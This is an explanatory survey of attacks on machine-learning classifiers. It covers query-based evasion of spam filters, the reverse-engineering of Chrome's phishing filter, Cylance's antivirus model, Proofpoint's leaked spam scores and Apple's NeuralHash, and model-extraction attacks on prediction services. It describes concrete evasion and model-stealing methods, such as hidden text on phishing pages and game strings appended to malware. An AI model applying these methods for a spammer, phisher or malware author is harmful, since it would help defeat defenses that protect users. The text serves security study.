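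Once the spammer knows the approximate weights, he needs to change only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, because changing any other feature would cost more for the same reduction in score. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any positive ε, he can come within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost with polynomially many queries.

This method doesn't work for words in an email, because a word is either present or absent. Under uniform costs, the method would pick "winner", which has the largest weight in the example filter, and reduce its feature by 1.8/1.6 = 1.125. That would take the feature from 1 to −0.125, an impossible value.

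### Features that are present or absent

A filter is much harder to learn about when its features are Boolean, meaning that they have only two possible values. Even determining whether a word ever affects the decision can be hard. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks any message whose weights add up to more than 12. The fourth word can change the decision only if the weights of some of the other three add up to exactly 12. Since 3 and 9 add up to 12, a message with just those two words passes, and adding the fourth gets it blocked. If the threshold were 11, the fourth word would never make a difference, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 11.

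Checking whether a feature has a witness pair takes a moment with three words, but with a hundred there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Lowd and Meek proved that the problem is NP-complete using subset sum, the well-known problem of deciding whether some of a set of numbers add up to a given total. Anyone can verify a proposed pair with two queries, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The proof doesn't depend on the weights being secret, so the filter's owner faces the same difficulty.

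A filter with Boolean features is still vulnerable to this kind of attack, because the spammer can ignore words that matter only in some contrived combination. Lowd and Meek give a simple method for the case where all changes to the message are equally undesirable to the spammer. He starts with a message he knows will pass and makes it more like his ideal email by undoing any change that turns out to be unnecessary and replacing any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes.

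For the prize email, he starts with "invoice meeting", which differs from the ideal in all four words. He puts "free" back, and the total is −0.8, which passes. He puts "winner" back, and the total is 0.8, which also passes. Removing either "invoice" or "meeting" gets the message blocked, so he keeps both. Finally, he tries removing both added words and one of the original words, but "free" alone and "winner" alone are both blocked. After six queries, he has his whole sales pitch plus two innocent words, and those two changes are the fewest that get it past the filter.

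The method doesn't always find the minimum number of changes, but it never stops at more than twice the minimum. Let G be the amount by which the ideal email's score exceeds the threshold, and let m be the fewest changes that get it past the filter. Together, those m changes lower the score by at least G, so the best of them lowers it by at least G/m. Suppose the spammer's current message has more than 2m changes, none of which he can undo. If he set any one of them aside, the remaining changes would lower the score by less than G. At least 2m changes remain, enough for m pairs, so some pair lowers the score by less than G/m. He can replace that pair with the best change from the minimum set and save one change. The full proof also deals with changes that the current message shares with the minimum set.

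The guarantee requires every change to make the email worse by the same amount. If some changes do more harm than others, replacing two with one may make the email worse, and the argument no longer works.

### How many queries it took

Lowd and Meek tested this method on the same two Hotmail filters. They gave the simulated spammer one of three vocabularies: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 English words chosen at random from the filter's features. They ran each combination of filter and vocabulary 1,000 times, starting each run from one legitimate email and one spam email. They also sped up the method, for instance by having the spammer remember changes that could no longer help.

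| Vocabulary and filter | Median words changed | Most words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
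| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median message was within 17% of the minimum cost in every setting, and the worst was 50% above it, compared with a theoretical limit of 100%. Reducing the vocabulary from 23,000 words to 1,000 cut the median number of queries to about a tenth and added at most 11 words to the median message. Common and random words worked about equally well, so a spammer who can test words against the filter evidently doesn't need to choose them carefully.

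These figures exclude failed runs. The spammer never found a witness pair in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, because he could change only words in the body of the email and other features, such as header properties, already determined the filter's answer. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually succeed by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

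The query counts are also large for a single email. Even 9,000 test messages, let alone 261,000, would be worth sending only for an advertisement that will go to a great many mailboxes. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they say that a spammer with some knowledge of email could manage with far fewer queries.

### Evading a filter without learning it

The method for continuous features estimates every weight before choosing what to change. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that the spammer can skip this step and so attack many filters whose rules would be impractical to learn.

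Their simplest case is a filter whose blocked region is convex, meaning that if the filter blocks two inputs, it also blocks every input on the straight line between them. Any filter that compares a weighted sum with a threshold has this property, and so do many filters with curved or many-sided boundaries. Suppose the spammer wants to know whether he can evade such a filter at a cost of at most C. If he measures cost with the weighted sum given earlier, the inputs within that limit form a diamond around his ideal input. Each corner of the diamond is reached by raising or lowering a single feature as far as C allows, so D features give 2D corners.

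He queries the corners. If the filter blocks them all, convexity implies that it blocks everything inside the diamond too, and he has to raise his budget. If a corner gets through, he has an evasion that costs C and can look for a cheaper one. Either way he narrows the range of possible minimum costs and repeats. The number of rounds he needs is

L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

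where C⁻ is the cost of a message he knows will pass, C⁺ is a cost at which he knows none will, and ε is the tolerance. With 1,000 features, a C⁻ that is 1,000 times C⁺, and a tolerance of 10%, L is 7. The spammer needs at most 7 × 2,000 = 14,000 queries.

Learning the boundary of an arbitrary convex region, by contrast, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, because the learner has to rule out every wrong guess about the boundary's shape. The spammer can stop as soon as he has a message that would evade the filter under every shape still possible, with little change from what he wanted to send. He never has to test the rest of the boundary, even though the possible shapes may differ greatly there.

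Some detectors instead accept a convex region of inputs. For example, an anomaly detector may accept anything close enough to a typical input. Testing the diamond's corners doesn't work here, because the diamond may touch the accepted region somewhere along an edge. Nelson and colleagues use a method that takes random samples from the accepted region and repeatedly cuts away the part farther from the ideal input. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, but it grows roughly with the fifth power. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ queries, more than any spammer could send.

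How the attacker measures changes to his message can matter just as much. Nelson and colleagues prove that if he uses straight-line distance instead of a sum of changes, and the blocked region is convex, any method needs exponentially many queries against some filters. For 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, their formula gives a minimum of more than 10³⁷ queries. This is the worst case over all convex shapes. A filter that uses a plain weighted sum isn't one of the hard cases, because its boundary is flat and the attacker can estimate its weights one at a time.

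### What secrecy of the weights is worth

A yes-or-no answer gives the spammer at most one bit of information. The First-N attack on naive Bayes used 3,083 queries on average, and the filter had almost 290,000 features, so the spammer received at most one bit for every 94 features. That is far too little to work out even which weights are positive and which are negative. The spammer still found a list of words, 59 of which would get half of the blocked spam delivered.

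Hiding a filter's parameters therefore doesn't by itself prevent evasion. An owner can keep every weight secret, and fully satisfy Hanzlik and colleagues' definition of model secrecy, while spammers use the filter's ordinary answers to get past it. Secrecy does make evasion harder. With a complete copy of the filter, a spammer might need to add as few as 2 words to get past a maximum entropy filter and 8 to get past a naive Bayes filter. Without a copy, he needed 9 and 29 words, and more than 60,000 test messages to find them. A large spammer could probably send that many messages, but a small one might not be able to.

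The experiments also gave the spammer some advantages he may not have in practice. Nelson and colleagues assume that he knows all the features and can query any combination of their values, whereas a real spammer has to send an actual email. Lowd and Meek's spammer knew only the features in a dictionary, about 8% of the total. Such limited knowledge can keep him from finding a witness pair, as happened in some runs. Lowd and Meek leave open when an attacker could work out unknown features from the filter's answers.

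They also assume that the filter answers consistently. An owner could make it answer wrongly now and then, but Lowd and Meek doubt that this would help much. If a filter gave the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, a spammer who sent each test message five times and took the majority answer would be wrong less than 1% of the time. He would need five times as many queries, but the owner would be misfiling some of everybody's mail. Limiting the errors to messages near the threshold would do less damage, but the spammer could then infer from inconsistent answers that he was close to it.

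A filter that changes is a more serious obstacle. Lowd and Meek added good words to the spam in 5,000 recent messages and retrained both filters with these messages as extra examples. Before retraining, the Best-N word lists had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, or slightly more, because the good words were now common in spam and no longer made a message look legitimate.

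The test didn't include a spammer who queried the retrained filter for new words. How long he would need depends on how many of his old words still worked and how quickly he could send queries. Nelson and colleagues note that queries that all start from the message he wants to deliver make his intentions easy to infer, so he might also attract attention. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that owners could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists of words.

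## How have the rules of deployed filters leaked?

A spammer may need thousands of test messages when a filter runs on somebody else's server, but if it runs on his own computer, he can test messages freely and inspect the program as it runs. Owners often have good reasons to put models on other people's machines anyway. Duy and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which can't wait for a remote server to answer, and medical institutions, whose security rules may forbid moving data elsewhere. Web browsers and antivirus programs also include detection rules.

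### The phishing filter in Chrome

Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, reverse-engineered the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which then had over a billion users. Chrome first compared each page's address with lists of known malicious sites. If the address wasn't listed, the filter scored the page, so Chrome could also catch phishing sites too new to be listed.

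A page that scored below 0.5 loaded normally. If a page scored 0.5 or more, Chrome sent its address to Google's servers, which could examine the page more thoroughly. Chrome blocked the page only if the servers confirmed that it was phishing. A phisher who got his page's score below 0.5 therefore also avoided the servers' checks.

The filter used logistic regression, like the four-word filter, but it could also give weights to combinations of features. It had 2,130 rules, each with a weight W and up to four features with values V between 0 and 1. It calculated the following total, L, and converted it into a score with the logistic function:

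L = Σ Wᵢ × Vᵢ₁ × Vᵢ₂ × …, summed over the rules

The filter multiplied the values within each rule, so a rule had no effect if the page lacked any of its features. The features described the page's address (such as whether it used a numeric IP address instead of a name), the page's structure (such as which domains it linked to), and phrases of one to five words in its text.

Chrome periodically downloaded an updated model from Google, and each copy of the browser had to hold the model in memory to score pages. Google publishes the source code of Chromium, the development version of Chrome, so the researchers could find the function that calculated the score. They paused the program there with a debugger, a tool for inspecting running software, and copied all the weights. The features were harder to read because Google had stored them as hashes.

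### Why hashing didn't hide the features

A hash function turns a string of any length into a code of fixed length. Chrome used SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the original string from a SHA-256 code. In one of the extracted rules, the researchers could see a weight of 2.52 next to a 64-character code, but not the feature the code stood for.

But anyone can hash a guess and check whether the codes match. If the four-word filter stored its words as hashes, a spammer could hash all 23,000 words in Lowd and Meek's dictionary and quickly find that "winner" has the weight 1.6. Hashing protects a string only if the string is hard to guess, like a long random password. A filter's features are useful only if they occur in real emails or web pages, so an attacker who collects enough emails or pages will also collect many of the features. Mixing a secret value into each string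 before hashing wouldn't help, because the browser would need the same value to check pages, and the attacker could read it from memory.

Liang and colleagues learnt from the code how Chrome formatted the strings. For example, it put "UrlTld=" before a top-level domain (the last part of a site's name, such as "com"). They then hashed likely strings of each type. A list of about 8,000 top-level domains revealed 69 features in about five minutes. The addresses of more than 30,000 old phishing pages revealed 171 in about four minutes, and a database of over two million web addresses revealed more.

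Searching with word sequences from large collections of text in seven languages turned up 292 of the phrases in about nine hours. Trying short combinations of letters, and of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, brought the total to 375.

| Features | In the model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Read directly from the code | 14 | 14 |
| Parts of addresses and links | 563 | 426 |
| Phrases | 432 | 375 |
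| Total | 1,009 | 815 |

With these features, the researchers reconstructed 1,807 of the rules completely (84.8%) and another 196 in part. They did less well on the rules with the largest weights, fully recovering 66 of the 100 strongest signs of phishing and 77 of the 100 strongest signs of a legitimate page.

Google could have used only longer phrases, since there are far too many combinations of five words for anyone to try them all. Liang and colleagues think this wouldn't help much, because an attacker can take guesses from real text, and a page of a thousand words contains only 996 sequences of five consecutive words.

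### Getting phishing pages past Chrome

Liang and colleagues took 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a site that tracks them, and tried two ways of lowering their scores. One added features that counted towards a page being legitimate, and the other removed features that counted towards phishing. Each method worked on all 100 pages. The researchers then put the altered pages on their own server and opened them in the latest version of Chrome, which displayed every one.

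On average, adding 2.2 structural features, 2.5 address features or 3.7 phrases was enough to get a page past the filter. An imitation of Chase Bank's login page originally scored 0.9986, which corresponds to a total L of 6.57. Adding six phrases lowered the score to 0.2784 and L to −0.95, so each phrase subtracted about 1.25 from L on average.

The phisher can hide these phrases from the victim by making the text the same colour as the background. According to Liang and colleagues, Google's developers had argued that a phisher couldn't disguise a page from their server's classifier and still keep it both usable and similar to the site it imitated. Hidden text makes this possible, at least against the filter in the browser.

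Removing suspicious features took more care, because a phrase could belong to one rule that raised the score and another that lowered it. The researchers wrote a script that removed features and recalculated the score until it had dropped enough, which never took more than five removals. On the Chase page, changing four phrases, for instance by making a singular word plural, lowered the score to 0.4591.

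Retraining would probably protect this filter less than it would protect a filter on a server. Each update delivers the new weights to attackers along with ordinary users, and an attacker who has already guessed a feature's hash doesn't have to guess it again. Liang and colleagues considered closing the source code and obfuscating the program, which means rewriting it to be hard to follow. They expected both measures to make attacks harder but not prevent them, because the attacker controls the computer that runs the program.

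### An antivirus program that favoured a game

Cylance, an antivirus company that BlackBerry bought in 2019, had obfuscated its product's code and encrypted the model inside it. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the small Australian security firm Skylight Cyber describes how it got past both protections.

The product had to decrypt the model to use it, so the key was in the code. But the researchers could start without the key. They wrote a short program that passed the encrypted model to the product's own scoring function, which gave them a score for any file they chose. The product's logs recorded these scores on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless.

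The model was a neural network with 7,000 features, many of which would have been hard to change without breaking a program. But a large number depended only on the text strings in a file. The product hashed each string and looked up the result in a stored list of hashes. As with Chrome, the researchers could read the hashes but not the strings, so they needed a good source of guesses.

Researchers found that Cylance's product had a list of exceptions, made up of a few dozen profiles of particular kinds of program. A file that closely resembled one of these profiles was treated as safe or malicious regardless of the neural network's score. One profile was named after an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to classify the game as harmless, which might have made it score any file containing strings from the game as safer.

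They bought the game, extracted the strings from its main program, and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. Mimikatz's score rose from −852 to 999. The added text didn't affect what the tool did. The researchers cut the addition from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes by checking the game's strings against the stored hashes.

The researchers then added the strings to 384 malicious files. About 84% got past the detector, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Adding the strings several times raised this to 88.54%. The researchers also ran altered files on machines protected by the product to check whether it would detect the files' behavior, and it didn't stop them.

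### How Cylance responded

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019 and called the method a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) rejected that, saying that the method worked on one component in certain circumstances. The company's own tests found a success rate of 50%, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) by the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities. The difference in success rate matters little to an attacker, who can test a file before using it and try another if it fails. The center likewise concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

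Cylance issued a fix within three days. It added checks for tampered features, changed the model to detect when some features had a disproportionate influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) says the company asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to check the fix. In early September, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition, but said it hadn't been able to test the business edition.

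Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that retraining the model wouldn't take long. But Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, argued that Cylance had added the preference for games because its product was blocking legitimate ones, so removing it might bring those errors back. If he was right, Cylance had been relying on the secrecy of a list of strings to protect a compromise it needed for accuracy, and it would still need a compromise after changing the list.

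### Spam scores in returned emails

An attacker can sometimes learn how a filter scores messages without having a copy of the software. Proofpoint sells email filters to organisations, and one of its filters wrote spam scores into each message's headers, the technical information that mail programs usually hide. The filter then passed the message to the customer's mail server, which could return it to the sender with the scores still attached if the recipient's address didn't exist. Anyone could therefore write to a made-up address at such an organisation and learn the message's scores.

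In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published scored emails and the code they had used to train a substitute model on them. If the four-word filter returned its totals, a spammer could send "free" and then "free invoice", see totals of 1.2 and 0.3, and work out that "invoice" had a weight of −0.9. He couldn't work out that weight from the filter's decisions alone.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry for this leak in the US government's software vulnerability database, says an attacker could use the copy to write emails that score more favourably. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, says the researchers did get malicious emails past the live filter.

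Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem as low severity. It said that the score was an intermediate result, which the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that most customers also had a newer filter that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. An attack could still succeed, since an intermediate score can influence the final decision, but a copy of the older model would probably be a less reliable guide to attacking organisations that used both filters.

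Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it reached their own servers, which would stop the returned messages. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective. These remedies are much easier than those available to Chrome or Cylance, because senders don't need to see the scores, while the Chrome and Cylance programs need their weights to work.

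### An image matcher on the iPhone

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse on its customers' devices. The system relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that converts an image into a short code. NeuralHash is meant to give the same code to copies of an image that differ only in size or compression, so that the system can match them. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 would give those copies completely different codes.

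Apple had included NeuralHash, under obfuscated names, in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system. *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX* (Ygvar, 2021) provided instructions for extracting the network and a reconstruction of the algorithm that ran on ordinary computers. In early tests, NeuralHash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Someone trying to evade the system could learn this from harmless pictures on their own computer, instead of risking exposure by testing prohibited images on the live system.

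The leak also let people search for false matches. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Tsai, 2021) quotes a report that someone claimed to have found two different images with the same code within hours. Roboflow, a computer vision company, describes a more worrying result, where people altered an image until its code matched that of an unrelated image they had chosen. An attacker who knew the code of a prohibited image could use this method to make innocent-looking pictures that the system would flag, and perhaps overwhelm Apple's human reviewers with them.

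Apple called the extracted version out of date and said it wouldn't use it in the final system, according to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*. If the new network also ran on phones, somebody could extract it in the same way, though images made for the old version might well not have worked against the new one. In *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, Schneier (2021) criticized Apple more broadly for considering the cryptography but not how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

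Roboflow suggested checking matches with a second, unrelated network. It tried this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to words, and CLIP could tell the real image from the crafted one. An image that fooled both networks would be much harder to make. The second check would be even more useful if Apple ran it on its own servers, where attackers couldn't study it.

### Leaks from running hardware

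Encrypting a model in memory would stop the debugger attack on Chrome, but a running program can also leak information through side channels. Attackers can measure how long a calculation takes, how much power it uses, or what electromagnetic signals the processor gives off.

Suppose the four-word filter runs on a sealed device and takes slightly longer whenever it finds one of its words, because it has to add a weight. A spammer who times the device while it checks single words would see a delay for "invoice" but not for "lunch". He would learn that "invoice" is a feature without reading the filter's memory. He couldn't tell from the delay alone whether the word counts for or against spam, but the filter's decisions could help him work that out.

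A programmer could remove this leak by making the filter take the same time for every word, but its power use might still vary between words. Hanzlik and colleagues' definition of model secrecy doesn't cover what an attacker might learn by measuring running time or power use.

The problem also affects hardware designed to keep programs secret from the computer's owner. Duy and colleagues report that many researchers have used side channels to extract confidential information from such hardware, and that some attacks specifically target machine learning. These attacks are generally harder than the Cylance attack, because the attacker has to turn indirect measurements into facts about the model. An attacker would have little reason to use them on a filter that anyone can install and debug.

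### What made the leaks useful

The four leaks differed in how many people one successful attack could reach, how long it would keep working, and how easily an attacker could change the input.

| System | Whom one attack could reach | How often the rules changed | What the attacker had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Users of the same model | Periodic downloads | Text, links or address of a page |
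| Cylance | Users of the same model | Retraining about every six months | Text at the end of a file |
| Proofpoint | Organisations relying on the older filter | Spam rules every five minutes | Wording of an email |
| NeuralHash | Phones with the same version | New version promised before launch | Crop, rotation or small details of an image |

Chrome's filter gave attackers the widest reach. A phisher could prepare a page once, test it on his own computer, and expect it to pass on other people's. Proofpoint's newer filter limited this advantage by scoring mail differently for each recipient, so a message that reached one inbox might be blocked from another. Malware detectors are harder to personalise in this way because whether a file is malicious doesn't usually depend on who receives it.

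Frequent updates help only if they change what the attacker relies on. Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, but didn't say how often it retrained the older model. New rules might catch a particular spam campaign while leaving most of that model's weights unchanged. Cylance's Permeh said the company retrained its model about every six months, which would have given an attacker a long time to use any strings they found.

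How easily an input can be changed depends on the feature as well as the type of file. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone can change any pixel and still have a valid picture. Programs break more easily, but Cylance's model gave so much weight to strings that the researchers who attacked it could leave the working parts of a malicious program alone. They succeeded without working out what most of the 7,000 features were.

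## How are parameters recovered through a prediction service?

Proofpoint's filter exposed its scores by accident, but many prediction services return a score with every answer because their customers want to know how reliable it is. A customer who knows what kind of formula produced the scores can treat the parameters as unknowns and solve for them.

### One equation for each answer

Suppose the four-word filter runs as a paid service that returns the probability of spam to three decimal places. The customer knows the four words and knows that the filter uses logistic regression. He can run the logistic formula backwards, which turns each probability p into a linear equation:

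ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + the weights of the words in the message

β is the constant from the first section, which equals minus the threshold. An empty message contains no words, so the service's answer to it gives β directly. The answer to each one-word message then gives that word's weight.

| Message | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.269 | −1.0 | β = −1.0, so the threshold is 1.0 |
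| "free" | 0.550 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 |
| "winner" | 0.646 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 |
| "invoice" | 0.130 | −1.9 | −1.9 + 1.0 = −0.9 |
| "meeting" | 0.109 | −2.1 | −2.1 + 1.0 = −1.1 |

Five queries recover all of the filter's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues note that the same method works for any logistic regression. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough as long as none of the resulting equations follows from the others. A model trained on millions of labelled examples therefore takes no more queries to copy than one with the same number of features trained on a hundred.

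They tried this on models trained on public data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy gave the same label as the original on every test input, and the two models' probabilities differed by less than one billionth. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand predictions, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. By the same arithmetic, copying a filter with 290,000 features, like Lowd and Meek's, would cost about $145.

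Models that choose among several labels have a separate set of weights for each label. Each answer contains several probabilities and so gives several equations, but these are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues solved them by starting with guessed parameters and adjusting them until the copy's probabilities matched those the service had returned. This worked about as well as the simple case and took roughly one query per unknown parameter, or fewer.

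The researchers used the same approach to copy a small neural network with 2,225 parameters and 20 hidden units, which are intermediate values calculated between input and output. After 1,112 queries the copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and after 11,125 queries on 99.96%. Neural networks are harder to copy this way because adjusting the copy's parameters can end at a set that fits imperfectly but that no small change improves.

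### When the service changes the input first

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. One recognised handwritten digits from 64 features and had ten labels, which gave it 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns. They recovered it with 650 queries for about seven cents. Another, which predicted people's income group, took 1,485 queries and cost fifteen cents. Both copies matched the originals on every tested input.

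The income model took more work because Amazon transformed the inputs before applying the weights. It sorted each number into one of several ranges and gave each range its own weight. An age of 37, for instance, might count only as "between 33 and 41". The researchers found the ranges by varying one number at a time and looking for where the probability jumped. They could then apply the same transformation themselves and solve for the weights as before.

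Amazon made this easier by accepting inputs with missing fields and setting the corresponding features to zero, so a query that filled in only one field produced an equation with one unknown. The ranges also revealed a little about the training data, because Amazon chose them so that each held an equal share of the training records.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, and each result determines the next test. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so there is no smooth formula to invert. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the score to recognise which leaf an input had reached.

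Suppose a spam filter's decision tree labels an email with five links "spam, 0.91". The attacker sends the same email with no links and gets "not spam, 0.84", so it reached a different leaf. He repeatedly halves the interval between zero and five until he finds that the answer changes between three links and four. He then does the same for every other feature of the email. Each new answer indicates another leaf, and he repeats the process from there until he finds no more.

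This can fail if two leaves have the same label and score, because the attacker may not notice when an input moves from one to the other. Leaving fields blank helps here too. BigML, another prediction service, accepted incomplete inputs, and when a tree reached a test on a blank field, it returned the answer stored at that point. The attacker can start with a blank input and fill in one field at a time. Only the field used in the tree's first test changes the answer. Once he knows that test, he moves on to the ones below it.

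The researchers first tried both versions on copies of eight public trees from BigML's gallery. One of these, an email spam classifier, had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct answers. The first version used 42,324 queries to produce a copy that agreed with this tree on 87.2% of test inputs. The second version, which left some fields blank, reached 99.7% agreement with 21,808 queries.

"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" describes extracting two decision trees from BigML's live service. Copying a tree trained on credit records took 1,150 queries, and copying one trained on a survey about steak took 4,013. Both copies gave the same outputs as the originals on every tested input. BigML let tree owners charge for predictions, so a customer who expected to need more than 1,150 predictions from the credit tree would have saved money by copying it.

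### When the service returns only labels

If a service returns only the label and withholds the scores, an attacker can still use Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features, provided the service accepts any number as a feature value. In the example filter, he submits fractional values for "free", and the label changes at about 0.833. At that point, 0.833 times the word's weight equals the threshold, so the weight is 1/0.833 = 1.2 times the threshold. The label changes at 0.625 for "winner", so its weight is 1.6 times the threshold. He can't work out the threshold itself from the labels, but he can predict the filter's labels without it.

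On linear models with two labels, Lowd and Meek's method took Tramèr and colleagues about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. They also tried a method that needed fewer queries, in which the attacker trains a copy on the answers to random queries, asks about the inputs that the copy is least sure of, and retrains it with those answers. With 827 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs. This method also worked when the service transformed the inputs before passing them to the model, while Lowd and Meek's does not.

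Models with more than two labels required about 26,000 queries for 99.9% agreement, around 100 times as many as with scores. For small neural networks, about 108,000 queries gave 99.2% agreement on test inputs and 98.2% on random ones. Choosing the queries strategically barely helped with these networks, and the researchers weren't sure that copying a model this way would save a customer money over paying for predictions.

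### Four kinds of copy

The copies described so far differ in how closely they match the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four goals. Exact extraction recovers the same architecture and parameters. Functionally equivalent extraction produces a model that gives the same output as the original for every input. Fidelity means that the copy agrees with the original on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, such as ordinary email. Task accuracy is the easiest goal, because the copy only has to be right as often as the original.

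A copy can be accurate without being faithful, meaning that it gives correct answers but doesn't reproduce the original model's mistakes. The example filter would wrongly block a message about a meeting whose winner gets a free lunch, since 1.2 + 1.6 − 1.1 = 1.7. A faithful copy would block it too, while an accurate one might let it through. A competitor would prefer the accurate copy, but according to Jagielski and colleagues, attacks prepared on a faithful copy are more likely to work on the original model.

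Exact extraction worked for the example filter, but it is impossible for many neural networks because different parameters can produce the same answers. Jagielski and colleagues consider networks built from ReLU neurons, which are very common. Such a neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can therefore at best find one of the many networks that behave identically.

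Even that can be impractical in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that output zero except on a tiny part of the input space. One with 30 neurons in a layer could give a nonzero output only when ten pixels all have particular values. Each pixel has 256 possible values, so an attacker may need on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴, to find the right combination. They also showed that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. In practice, an attacker therefore has to assume that the target isn't one of these cases.

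### Settings chosen before training

An attacker may also want a model's hyperparameters, because good ones can be expensive to find. Jagielski and colleagues say that searching for the best architecture, training algorithm and settings often costs more than the final training run.

Tramèr and colleagues recovered some settings by trial and error. They attacked the model once under each plausible assumption, compared the resulting copies with the original, and kept the assumption that gave the best match. Every attempt can use the same set of the model's answers, so testing more assumptions requires no extra queries. They used this method to work out how Amazon's service handled several labels and missing values, which its documentation didn't explain.

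Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, cite Wang and Gong (2018) for attacks aimed at hyperparameters. One that an attacker can calculate is the strength of the penalty that keeps weights small. Training often chooses the weights w that minimise

loss(w) + λ × Σ wᵢ²

where the loss measures the errors on the training data and λ is the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, a tiny change to any weight leaves the total unchanged, so the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ must equal −2λwᵢ. Suppose the attacker has recovered the weight of 1.2 for "free" and finds that the loss has a slope of −0.24 there. Then λ = 0.24 / (2 × 1.2) = 0.1. Every other weight gives another estimate of the same number, which he can average to reduce errors. The catch is that he needs the training data, or something very close to it, to calculate the loss.

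### Following the bends in a neural network

Tramèr and colleagues treated a neural network as a system of equations and searched for an approximate solution. Carlini and colleagues instead used the geometry of ReLU networks to calculate the weights directly. They compared the task to breaking a cipher, because many ciphers also alternate secret linear steps with publicly known non-linear ones.

As the input to a ReLU network moves in a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes abruptly. An attacker who receives precise numerical outputs can find these changes by comparing the outputs for inputs that lie very close together.

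Suppose one neuron calculates max(0, 2x − y − 1) from two inputs x and y, and the network multiplies the result by 3. The neuron contributes nothing on one side of the line 2x − y = 1, and on the other it adds 6 to the output's slope in the x direction and −3 to its slope in the y direction. The attacker measures both slopes on each side of the line and subtracts, which gives 6 and −3 because the other neurons' contributions to the slopes are the same on both sides and cancel. The two weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to −1, and the position of the line gives the bias on the same scale.

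The attacker still doesn't know on which side of the bend the neuron is active, because a neuron that calculated max(0, −2x + y + 1) would produce exactly the same bend. Researchers call the weights without their overall sign the neuron's "signature", and finding that sign "sign recovery". Once the attacker has recovered a whole layer, he can calculate its outputs and start on the next.

Carlini and colleagues used this method to extract a network with about 100,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. The extraction took roughly three million queries, or 30 for each parameter, and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. They assumed the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as inputs, and received outputs calculated with 64-bit precision, far more than most services provide.

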